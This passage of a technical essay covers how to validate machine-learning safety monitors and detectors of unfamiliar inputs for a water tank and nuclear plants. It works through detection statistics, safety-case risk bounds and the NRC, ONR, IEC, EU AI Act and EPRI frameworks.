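Suppose a detector checks every reading of the tank, flags 95% of stressed readings and raises false alarms on 5% of normal ones. There are 1,440 readings in a day, so normal operation produces about 72 false alarms. If 0.1% of readings are stressed, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

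or under 2%. Operators who receive fifty false alarms for every true one will soon stop responding to them, and an automatic shutdown that acted on this detector would make the plant impossible to run.

Published tests can hide the false alarms. Half of the test inputs in *TS-OOD* were unfamiliar, and at that proportion 95% of the same detector's alarms would be true. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, so it does not reveal the false alarms either.

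Raising the threshold until only 0.1% of normal readings exceed it reduces false alarms to between one and two a day. If the scores are bell-shaped, as before, the detector then flags 58% of stressed readings instead of 95%, and about 37% of its alarms are true.

The engineers could instead require three flagged readings in a row. If errors on successive readings were independent, false alarms would drop to about one every five or six days, and the detector would still find 86% of stressed episodes on the first three readings. However, successive inputs to the tank network overlap almost completely, so an unusual but harmless hour will often produce a long run of false alarms. The rule also delays detection by two minutes, which is acceptable in an ordinary supply failure but too long on the hottest afternoon, when the monitor has only 100 seconds.

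### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong forecasts

The owner wants to know which forecasts are wrong, but a detector only flags inputs that differ from the training data. It would flag a water temperature of 36 °C, which is just outside the envelope, though the tank's forecast may still be good. It can also miss a gauge that has drifted by 10 cm, because every reading can look ordinary even when the forecast is dangerously high.

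*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measures how many of an image classifier's errors a perfect detector would catch, meaning one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. The tests covered two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which included new kinds of object, changes such as blur, and deliberate attacks. Even for new kinds of object, where the classifier can never be right, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in over half of the tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on the other two types of image.

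It would also have rejected many correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of images, one classifier's accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 80.4%. A perfect detector would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one if the brightened images count as unfamiliar, and would accept every answer, including the roughly one in five that are wrong, if they count as familiar.

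Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a detector by how many of the model's errors it catches. They also suggest defining what is normal using only the training cases that the model gets right. For one detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without many more false rejections. For the tank, the engineers would fit the detector only to hours that the network forecast well, then test it on simulated demands that the network forecast badly.

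An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), had even more discouraging results. Across 79 data sets, the three detectors it tested were no more accurate overall than random guessing. One tried to reconstruct the image, another checked whether values inside the network stayed within the range seen in training, and the third used the network's confidence. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect, the reconstruction method scored 0.81 for traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 for the same signs in heavy fog. On familiar traffic signs, false alarms reduced the score of the whole system from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64.

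Both studies are several years old, and the 2021 benchmark used a small network. Newer detectors may well do better on images, but the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions applies to any model. The large difference between the snow and fog results is a good reason to test each type of stress separately.

### What a detector can learn from normal data

Detection also has mathematical limits that apply to any algorithm. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They consider an algorithm that trains only on familiar data. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve. This must hold for every kind of unfamiliar data in an agreed set.

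Their first impossibility result concerns overlap, where the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose dips towards 2.4 m make up 2% of the tank's ordinary hours. After the controller change, every hazardous hour starts with the same kind of dip. A detector can either flag dips or accept them, and the better choice depends on how common hazardous hours are:

| Share of hazardous hours | Error if it flags dips | Error if it accepts dips |
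|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |

The training data are the same in both rows, so no algorithm that uses only those data can make the right choice in both. Counting a missed hazard as worse than a false alarm changes the point at which flagging becomes better, but the choice still depends on a share that the normal records don't contain. Fang and colleagues prove that if the agreed set includes every possible distribution, detection is not learnable for any model that can give different answers to different inputs.

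Even without the overlap, if the unfamiliar data can be anything that never occurs in normal operation, detection is not learnable for models of limited capacity that can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. For standard fully connected networks, it becomes learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital readings satisfy that condition, but this helps little in practice, because even if each of the tank's 240 readings could take only 100 values, there would be $10^{480}$ possible inputs.

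Detection becomes learnable under narrower conditions. If there are finitely many distributions of familiar data and the inputs are bounded, the requirement is that a single detector can perform almost as well as possible on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration at the same time. A complete supply failure meets this requirement if the inflow never drops to zero in normal operation, but the dips do not meet it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

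*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, where the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. This improves the theory, but an owner who does not know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive may still be unable to tell whether the plant's records are sufficient. It is safer to list the expected types of stress, simulate each one and report the detector's performance on each.

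### The time a fallback needs

A detector's alarm is useful only if something can still be done. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, treat the reaction as a separate design step and observe that most research covers only detection. Four times have to fit together:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \le t_{\text{hazard}}$$

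For the tank, $t_{\text{hazard}}$ is ten minutes in an ordinary supply failure and six minutes and forty seconds on the hottest afternoon.

Suppose the detector flags the input at the next reading, at most a minute after the failure. The software could then replace the network's forecast with the water balance, which takes almost no time to calculate. Or it could ask an operator to find out what is wrong, which might take three minutes. In both cases, the operators then need their usual five minutes to open the reserve supply. The conventional alternative is the float switch at 2.2 m, which works without the detector or an operator. Suppose its emergency valve takes 30 seconds to open.

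| Fallback | Ordinary supply failure | Hottest afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Water balance, then operators open the reserve | 4 minutes to spare | 40 seconds to spare |
| Operator investigates, then opens the reserve | 1 minute to spare | 2 minutes 20 seconds too late |
| Float switch at 2.2 m | 1 minute 30 seconds to spare | 50 seconds to spare |

The operator's judgement is the most flexible fallback because a person can recognise a fault that nobody planned for. It is also the slowest, and it comes too late under the stress conditions that make the detector necessary. A plant that relies on it needs a larger tank, an earlier alarm or a faster second fallback.

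The best fallback also depends on why the input is unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues note in their survey that a backup sensor can replace a faulty one, but that the response to a new kind of input should not depend on a better prediction. If the level gauge is stuck, the water balance starts from a false level and may be no better than the network, but the float switch still works because it does not use the gauge. Neither the reserve nor the emergency supply helps if it draws on the same failed water main.

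False alarms also affect the choice. Switching to the water balance by mistake 72 times a day does little harm, but opening an emergency valve that often would be harmful. If the simpler method is easy enough to run continuously, the engineers may not need a detector for it. They can run it alongside the network and raise the alarm whenever either forecast falls below 2.0 m. This produces more false alarms than using the network alone, but the water balance still runs when a detector would have missed an unfamiliar input.

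### When the model and the detector fail together

Suppose the tank's network misses 5% of stressed demands and the detector fails to flag 10% of them. If the fallback always works once the detector has flagged a problem, the plant is unprotected only when both fail. The probability of that is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model misses}) \times P(\text{detector fails} \mid \text{model misses})$$

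If the model and the detector fail independently, the probability that both fail on a demand is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If the detector fails on every demand that the model misses, the probability is 5% and the detector adds no protection. The probability could be below 0.5% if the detector works best where the model is weakest.

How much the failures depend on each other can decide whether the tank meets its target, which is a miss rate of 0.002 for the whole protective function. If 10% of demands are stressed and we ignore misses on the others, the overall miss rate is 0.0005 with independent failures, which is below the target, and 0.005 in the worst case, which is above it.

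It is hard to defend the claim that the model and the detector are independent when both learn from the same records and read the same sensors. A stuck gauge can make the forecast wrong and also make the input look normal. A model's own confidence score has the same problem. Farhad and colleagues warn that the score is prone to the same noise and biases as the model because both learn from the same data. A detector that has its own level sensor, or is based on physical equations, is more plausibly independent, although a power failure could still disable both it and the model.

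The engineers can test for this dependence, rather than assume there is none, by counting how many of the model's misses in simulation the detector flags. If it flags all of 29 misses, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 10% of the model's misses. At a miss rate of 5%, finding 29 misses takes about 580 stressed demands. Testing the detector on stressed demands in general would not measure how often it fails on the model's misses, because the model handles most of those demands well.

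### Better models and less effective safety monitors

Retraining changes which demands the model misses, so it can also change how well the detector compensates for those misses. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate braking system used a laser scanner and conventional software to detect obstacles. The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios, first without the braking system and then with it. They let the braking system act only in the last two seconds before a crash, a limit based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the reaction time and the braking distance.

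The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network in normal traffic and with twice as many vehicles.

| | Version 2, normal | Version 5, normal | Version 2, more vehicles | Version 5, more vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the braking system | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the brakes prevented | 76% | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the braking system | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.204 |

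The fifth version drove better than the second, but the complete car crashed slightly more often in normal traffic and 18% more often with more vehicles. Further training had removed many of the mistakes that the brakes could correct, so they could correct a smaller share of those that remained. An engineer who assumed that the brakes were still as effective as with the second version would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic conditions, 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

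Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was immature and far too dangerous for real roads, and that the experiment proves only that the effect can occur, not that it is common. The simulation also left out crashes caused by unnecessary braking, so a real braking system could do worse than these figures.

The same could happen to the tank. If retraining reduces the network's misses from 5% to 3% of stressed demands, but the detector fails on 40% of those misses instead of 10%, the share of unprotected stressed demands rises from 0.5% to 1.2%. Separate tests would show a better network and an unchanged detector, so the engineers have to test the new network and the detector together on the same demands to find the increase.

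## Combining the evidence and what regulators accept

The tank's engineers may now have a sampled test, a proof about the forecast, a calculation of how far the water can fall and a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Each depends on its own assumptions, and none shows by itself that the tank is safe. A safety case combines them into one argument that an outsider can check.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

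A safety case begins with a claim about a stated use, such as "the tank's protection fails on at most 2 in 1,000 demands". Its writers break this claim into smaller ones and argue that together these are enough to support it. Each of the smallest claims rests on evidence, such as a test report, a proof or a maintenance record.

The safety argument is often weakest where it uses a guarantee about a model to support a claim about the plant. Engineers can make these weak points visible by recording each guarantee with the assumption it depends on and a check that would show when that assumption stops holding.

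| Guarantee | Assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is never more than 0.1 m above the water balance | All readings lie within the envelope, and the plant runs the verified network | Range check every minute, and a comparison of the network file with the verified copy |
| No alarm means no fall below 2.0 m in the next ten minutes | The net outflow rises by at most 0.2 m³ a minute after a forecast | Comparison of successive flow readings |
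| The monitor misses fewer than 0.001 of simulated demands | The simulator matches the tank and its supply controller | A two-minute stop of the supply every year, and a log of controller settings |
| All of the above, applied to the real water level | The level gauge is accurate to 2 cm | A dipstick reading every five weeks |

A check on an assumption is useful only if it still works when the assumption is false. For example, engineers cannot detect a gauge's drift from later readings of the same gauge. Some assumptions have no practical check, such as that the simulator leaves out no important physics. Engineers then have to defend the assumption with design documents and expert review, and allow for the chance that it is false.

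### Adding up the risk

Let $M$ be a missed alarm on a demand, $A$ the event that all assumptions hold, and $D$ the event that a check has detected a failed assumption in time. A bar means that the event does not happen. Every missed alarm then falls into one of three cases:

$$P(M) = P(M \cap A) + P(M \cap \bar{A} \cap \bar{D}) + P(M \cap \bar{A} \cap D)$$

Suppose that a detected failure always triggers a fallback that works, so the last term is zero. The first term is at most the chance of a miss given that the assumptions hold. The middle term is at most the chance that an assumption fails undetected, whether or not the monitor then misses. This gives

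$$P(M) \le P(M \mid A) + P(\bar{A} \cap \bar{D})$$

A miss while the assumptions hold contributes 0.0001 and an undetected failure of the assumptions contributes 0.005, for a total of 0.0051. A proof ten times tighter would lower the total to 0.00501, and a perfect proof would lower it to 0.005, still 2.5 times the tank's target of 0.002.

The 0.005 could come from the level gauge alone. Suppose the gauge drifts by more than 2 cm once every ten years on average, and staff check it every five weeks. Each drift then goes unnoticed for two and a half weeks on average, so the gauge is off by more than 2 cm about 0.5% of the time. Weekly checks reduce this to about 0.1%. Adding the miss rate of 0.001 supported by a test of 2,995 demands without a miss brings the total to about 0.002. If staff check only every five weeks, the total stays at about 0.005 even with a test of 30,000 demands. Weekly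 dipstick checks therefore reduce the total more than extra simulations do, although a total of 0.002 leaves no allowance for the operators or the reserve valve.

The 0.5% figure assumes that demands are no more likely when the gauge is wrong than when it is right. A hot summer that disturbs the gauge and wears out the supply pump would break that assumption. The bound does not require independence, but its second number must apply to the moments when demands occur rather than to an average day.

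The chance that at least one assumption fails undetected is at most the sum of the separate chances, so a guarantee with many assumptions can provide less assurance than a looser one with few. If each assumption has a 0.0005 chance of failing undetected, adding these chances to the miss rate gives a total of 0.0036 for a proof with a miss rate of 0.0001 and seven assumptions, compared with 0.002 for a test with a miss rate of 0.001 and two assumptions.

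The bound can also be too pessimistic, since it counts every undetected failure as a missed alarm. If simulations show that the monitor misses at most 30% of demands when the gauge has drifted, the 0.005 becomes 0.0015. But the last term applies again if the fallback sometimes fails. If checks detect a failed assumption on 5% of demands and the fallback fails on 1% of those, the total rises by 0.0005.

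As with separate tests for each kind of demand, 95% confidence in the sum takes 97.5% confidence in each of the two numbers.

None of this covers an assumption that nobody wrote down. For example, the table has no entry for reverse flow through a broken supply pipe, so the calculated total omits it, even though it can add to the real total.

### The layered scheme

Bensalem and colleagues propose a more systematic way to carry guarantees from the learned model up to the whole system. They begin with simulation and testing of the complete system, and then analyse the learned component in detail. At the top is a property $\varphi$ in temporal logic, with a statistical guarantee on the error in judging whether the system satisfies it:

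$$P(\text{err}(\varphi) \le \varepsilon) > 1-\delta$$

The formula has to include the learned component, through either a model-level statement, which gives the failure rate over all possible next inputs, or an instance-level statement, which concerns the input at hand. Bensalem and colleagues consider the model-level statement sufficient if the component's failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere. In the tank, a bad gauge could give both the network and the supply controller wrong readings, so the engineers would need instance-level statements about the current hour of readings.

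For the component, the scheme adds a runtime monitor that watches the network. It works in four steps:

1. The software records the network's internal values for many past decisions, along with whether each decision was right.
2. It groups similar records and encloses each group in a box.
3. Boxes around right decisions are positive, and boxes around wrong ones are negative.
4. In operation, the software accepts a new decision that lands in a positive box and rejects one that lands in a negative box.

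Two statistical guarantees support this. One bounds the error rate within each box, and the other concerns how reliably the monitor detects whether a future input lies in a confirmed box. Bensalem and colleagues leave deriving a combined guarantee to future work.

A simple combination is possible. If box $i$ receives a share $w_i$ of inputs and has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_i$, and a share $u$ lands outside all boxes, the overall error rate is at most

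$$\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon_i + u$$

if every input outside the boxes counts as an error. The difficulty is the amount of data. With 50 boxes, an error limit of 0.001 for each and 95% confidence in all of them together, each box needs 6,905 cases without an error, or about 345,000 in total. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Bensalem and colleagues suggest, would require about 3.5 million cases per box, because it takes no advantage of errors being rare. The cases also have to be different from those used to draw the boxes. And if stress changes the shares $w_i$ and $u$, the sum changes too.

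Methods for extending a guarantee from a component to the whole system are also incomplete. The tank's safety property involves several successive forecasts that share most of their readings, so the engineers cannot treat the errors as independent and multiply their rates. Bensalem and colleagues add that developers who rely on simulation need a rigorous argument that simulated data match real data. A simulated image that looks realistic to a person may still differ from a camera's image in ways that affect a neural network.

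### When a change voids the evidence

A list of assumptions also shows what to redo after a change. Evidence no longer applies if it describes something that no longer exists, such as a network before engineers retrained it, or if the change breaks an assumption listed with it. Engineers can keep the remaining evidence.

| Change to the tank | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that still applies |
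|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the network | Tests, proofs and error margins for the old network, and joint tests with its detector | Checks of the simulator and the float switch |
| A supplier compresses the network to 8-bit weights | Tests and proofs for the original network | Checks of the simulator and the float switch |
| A technician changes the supply controller's setting | Simulated demands and error margins based on the old setting | The proof that the forecast stays close to the water balance |
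| A drought makes stressed demands more common | Average miss rates and average coverage | Proofs within the envelope, and separate tests for each kind of demand |
| A fitter installs an identical level gauge | None, once a dipstick confirms its accuracy | All |

Gradual changes such as droughts happen without a change request to prompt a review. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, distinguishes two kinds of gradual change. Data drift occurs when the original data no longer represent the data in operation, which a drought would cause for the tank. Model drift occurs when the model no longer represents the physical process, which a leak in the tank would cause.

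Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reached a similar view after working through two uses of AI image recognition with nuclear companies. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) advises that not every change requires complete revalidation, and that plants should define in advance how they will judge a change's effect on inputs, data quality, model behaviour and downstream safety functions. It does not set thresholds for these effects, so each plant must choose its own. For the tank, a threshold might be a dipstick difference of more than 2 cm, or more than one stressed demand in ten.

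Outside suppliers make this harder. A supplier may update a model without telling the plant's operator exactly what changed, or may treat its training data as confidential. Unless the operator can find out whether the network's weights have changed, it cannot tell whether the old proof still applies. ONR wants contracts to provide for secure, traceable updates, and legal responsibility stays with the operator.

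### The NRC's rules and its graded approach

According to Iyengar, federal regulation 10 CFR 50.65 requires US nuclear plants to monitor how effective their maintenance is, and 10 CFR 50.55a incorporates an engineering code with requirements for testing components in service. A learned monitor that replaces one of these tests has to satisfy the same regulations.

In February 2026, the NRC issued a report on how closely its staff should examine such monitors, *On the Application of a Risk Informed Graded Approach for Advanced Condition Monitoring Programs*. Iyengar lists four factors:

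- how important the monitored equipment is to safety, on the four-class scale of 10 CFR 50.69;
- whether the monitor describes a condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one;
- what happens if the monitor malfunctions or leads to a wrong action;
- whether the technology is proven or new.

A learned monitor that forecasts the condition of an important safety valve would need close scrutiny on all four factors if staff skip a test when it raises no alarm, while a simple temperature trend on an office chiller would need very little. The factors determine how much evidence a reviewer should want, but not what miss rate is acceptable. A new kind of network is also rated as novel whether or not it comes with a proof, so reviewers would have to give credit for good evidence later in the review.

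Applicants are already planning to use condition monitoring in this way. The NRC records that TerraPower, which is developing a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, intends to meet parts of two engineering codes through continuous condition monitoring. The reactor's main safety-related components are air-operated valves, and engineers would use the monitoring data to decide when to maintain them.

The NRC has so far preferred guidance to new regulations. It says a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the review identified potential gaps in 71 guides, which existing AI standards did not readily fill. The review recommended, among other things, guidance on systematic testing and documentation for rare events, which are the main difficulty under stress. The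 working group considering these recommendations ranked new regulations among the least desirable options, along with relying on industry standards or changing nothing. The group acknowledged that without guidance, neither an applicant nor a reviewer can easily tell whether a submission is complete.

### A mock submission for a sodium system

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which the NRC had two national laboratories rehearse a review to find out what one might involve. Argonne prepared a safety submission for a monitor, and Sandia developed a method for evaluating it.

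The monitor tracks a system that purifies liquid sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactors. It compares the readings with a physics model whose parameters are fitted to training data. Differences between the two are symptoms of a fault. A probabilistic program combines these symptoms with prior probabilities to rank the possible faults in components and sensors.

Sandia's method has two steps. The first is to check whether the submission is ready for review by rating it on four levels in each of five areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For performance, a test on a broad benchmark reaches the second level and a test on the specific task reaches the third. The top level requires high confidence, testing with the end user and a strong treatment of uncertainty. The second step is to assess how each area affects the safety of the whole system.

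The reviewers asked questions that were more specific than the levels. They asked how the developers had divided the data for training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input and what happened when a faulty sensor was removed. They also asked how the plant would set the alarm threshold, check the uncertainty estimates and decide when to recalibrate.

Their question about prior probabilities matters especially under stress. Suppose that a gauge fault in the tank is normally ten times as likely as a leak, and that the observed symptom is twice as likely with a leak. The odds are then five to one for a gauge fault, and the program gives a leak a probability of 17%. After an earthquake, leaks might be ten times as likely as before. The probability of a leak given the same symptom would then be 67%, but a program that still uses the old priors would put it at 17%.

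Vilim and colleagues conclude that developers should think about deployment much earlier, and that the most accurate model may not make the safest system. They leave for future work how to derive the required accuracy from its effect on system safety. The combined bound is one way to do that for the tank. Their example is easier than many because it uses a physics model with fitted parameters, which gives reviewers equations to examine, unlike a neural network.

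### The joint principles and RegLab

In their 2024 paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. The boundary between advice and independent action depends partly on whether there is time to check an output. If people cannot verify it before someone has to act on it, either the system has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage. The tank monitor is close to independent action even though an operator opens the valve, because there is no time to investigate a forecast on the hottest afternoon.

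The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) recommend using the simplest suitable technology alongside AI, and limiting the AI's outputs with conventional systems. They believe testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They also state that there is currently no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system.

A test of 2,995 independent demands does bound a miss rate if the demands follow the operational profile, so that last statement is too strong if taken literally. But the regulators are right that the bound cannot be applied directly to a plant, where the profile may change and assumptions may fail undetected. A safety case that reports only the test result leaves out these possibilities, which make up the larger part of the risk.

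The earlier exercise on running a plant closer to its limits was part of the Nuclear Energy Agency's (NEA) RegLab project, which worked through a hypothetical case. According to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, about 30 regulators, plant operators and developers met in Toronto in October 2025 to consider an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The project published its report in 2026. Participants found explainability essential for supporting a safety justification but not enough on its own where the safety consequences are high, according to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*.

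In the tank example, suppose the level gauge sticks at 3.0 m while the water is draining. The software may give the explanation that the forecast is high because the level has been steady for an hour. This accurately describes the network's calculation, but the level is actually falling. An operator who has only the explanation might become more confident in the wrong forecast, but could find the error with a second gauge.

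RegLab's participants also wanted evidence that the data are representative and well managed. Their recommendations included working groups on standards for verifying and validating AI, on practical limits to its use, and on managing the remaining risk with several layers of protection.

### IEC and ISO standards

The safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 set numerical targets for a protective function, whatever technology it uses. The standard's methods for showing that software is good enough depend on engineers being able to trace the program back to a specification, which works poorly for a neural network whose behaviour comes from training data. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against that use at SIL 2 and above.

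ISO and IEC addressed the gap in 2024 with a technical report, *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), which sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing functional safety standards to the first class, but need additional methods for the second to cover what those standards do not. No known set of methods is enough for the third. A small tank network with a proof over its whole envelope could reasonably be placed in the second class. Because a technical report sets no requirements, ISO and IEC have also been working on a specification that does, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

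Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology has published guidance that extends the approach of IEC 61508 to AI. ONR says it covers ten areas of risk and gives advice on hazard analysis, data selection and verification. ONR's project also looked at AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. AMLAS provides a structure for the argument, but developers still have to decide which tests or proofs will support each claim.

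### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest binding law here, and it covers more than nuclear power. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act's preamble is a system that monitors water pressure. An AI system for a cooling tank that serves only a chemical plant may fall outside this list, although a separate part of the Act covers safety components of certain regulated products.

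Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. They must also test the system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit its purpose. The Act leaves the choice of threshold to the provider. For critical infrastructure, providers can generally assess compliance themselves, without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start do not count as substantial, so providers have good reason to specify in advance how they will retrain a model.

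These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### SAFERai.power

Power companies in the United States are developing a shared framework. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) announced SAFERai.power on 6 August 2026, with more than 25 founding members. They include utilities, technology companies and regulators, according to the American Public Power Association.

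Under EPRI's *SAFERai*, each important use of AI would have a risk file describing its purpose, data, limitations, test results and conditions for reassessment. The supplier and the power company would provide separate evidence, since a sound product can be unsafe with the wrong settings or untrained staff. This matches the distinction between a guarantee about a model and a claim about a plant. EPRI also lists changes in weather, grid layout and load patterns as reasons a model's performance may drift.

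EPRI plans to publish the first version of its framework, with templates for safety cases, 13 to 18 months after the project's start, and the full set of software tools in 2028. Companies that deploy grid monitors before then will have to design their own evidence. Members pay between $15,000 and $40,000 a year and contribute about 80 hours of expert time.

Among these documents, only IEC 61508 gives a numerical target for a protective function, and it includes no method for showing that a learned model meets that target.

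| Document or scheme | Binding? | Validation method for learned models | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.65 and 50.55a | Yes, for US nuclear plants | None specific to them | None specific to them |
| NRC graded approach | No | None in Iyengar's outline | None in Iyengar's outline |
| NRC, Argonne and Sandia exercise | No | Readiness levels and review questions | No |
| Joint principles of 2024 | No | No | No |
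| RegLab | No | None in NEA's summary, which calls for standards | None in NEA's summary |
| ONR sandbox report | No | Refers to AMLAS | No |
| IEC 61508 | Only where a law, regulator or contract requires it | None specific to them | Yes, by integrity level |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Describes possible methods | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Tests against metrics the provider chooses | Left to the provider |
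| SAFERai.power | No | In development | None in EPRI's outline |

### Advice or protection

Regulators and developers disagree about how long learned models should stay in an advisory role, with conventional equipment providing the protection. The argument for keeping them there is that the required evidence is much easier to obtain. If the tank's float switch fails on 1% of demands, independently of the monitor, the two together meet the target of 0.002 as long as the monitor misses no more than 20% of demands. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 14 demands without a miss, compared with 1,497 if the monitor has to meet the target alone.

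Research for ONR supports this position. It has so far found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but it concluded that plants can use AI successfully in many applications if they combine it with other technology. Nuclear News reports that RegLab's participants also considered using AI as a secondary analysis to supplement conventional methods.

Those who want monitors to do more than advise point out that a monitor that only advises gets no credit in the safety case. The float switch alone misses the tank's target by a factor of five, so the owner would have to buy more conventional protection even if the monitor is very good. For some hazards, no such equipment is available. The Canadian, British and American regulators acknowledge that conventional technology cannot always prevent the consequences of an AI failure, although they treat this as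 a reason for caution. They also accept that some benefits can outweigh the risk, such as when a machine takes over dangerous work from people.

ONR's project explicitly aimed to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and greater safety significance. ONR expects operators to compare AI with the alternatives over the plant's whole life when they argue that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A rule that kept every learned model advisory would exclude more autonomous uses before operators had compared them with the alternatives.

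An advisory role can also hide a plant's dependence on the model. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the advice is wrong, the turbine trips more often, and each trip places a demand on the reactor's protection system. Operators can also come to depend on a monitor. Suppose they used to notice 60% of supply failures on their own, but stop watching once a monitor warns them of 90%. If the monitor warns of only 50% under stress, they will catch fewer failures in a heat wave than they did without it.

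The argument is stronger for keeping conventional protection wherever it exists and giving the monitor limited credit once tests under stress conditions support it. The tank's owner needs a monitor that catches 80% of demands, which is a modest claim, and can stop calling it "advisory" once the safety case relies on it. The main weakness is that a fault could disable both the monitor and the switch.

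It is less clear how a plant should move beyond that. ONR suggests extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until the operator understands the risks better. That works for equipment that faces a demand every week, but the tank would face about one demand in two years of such a trial.
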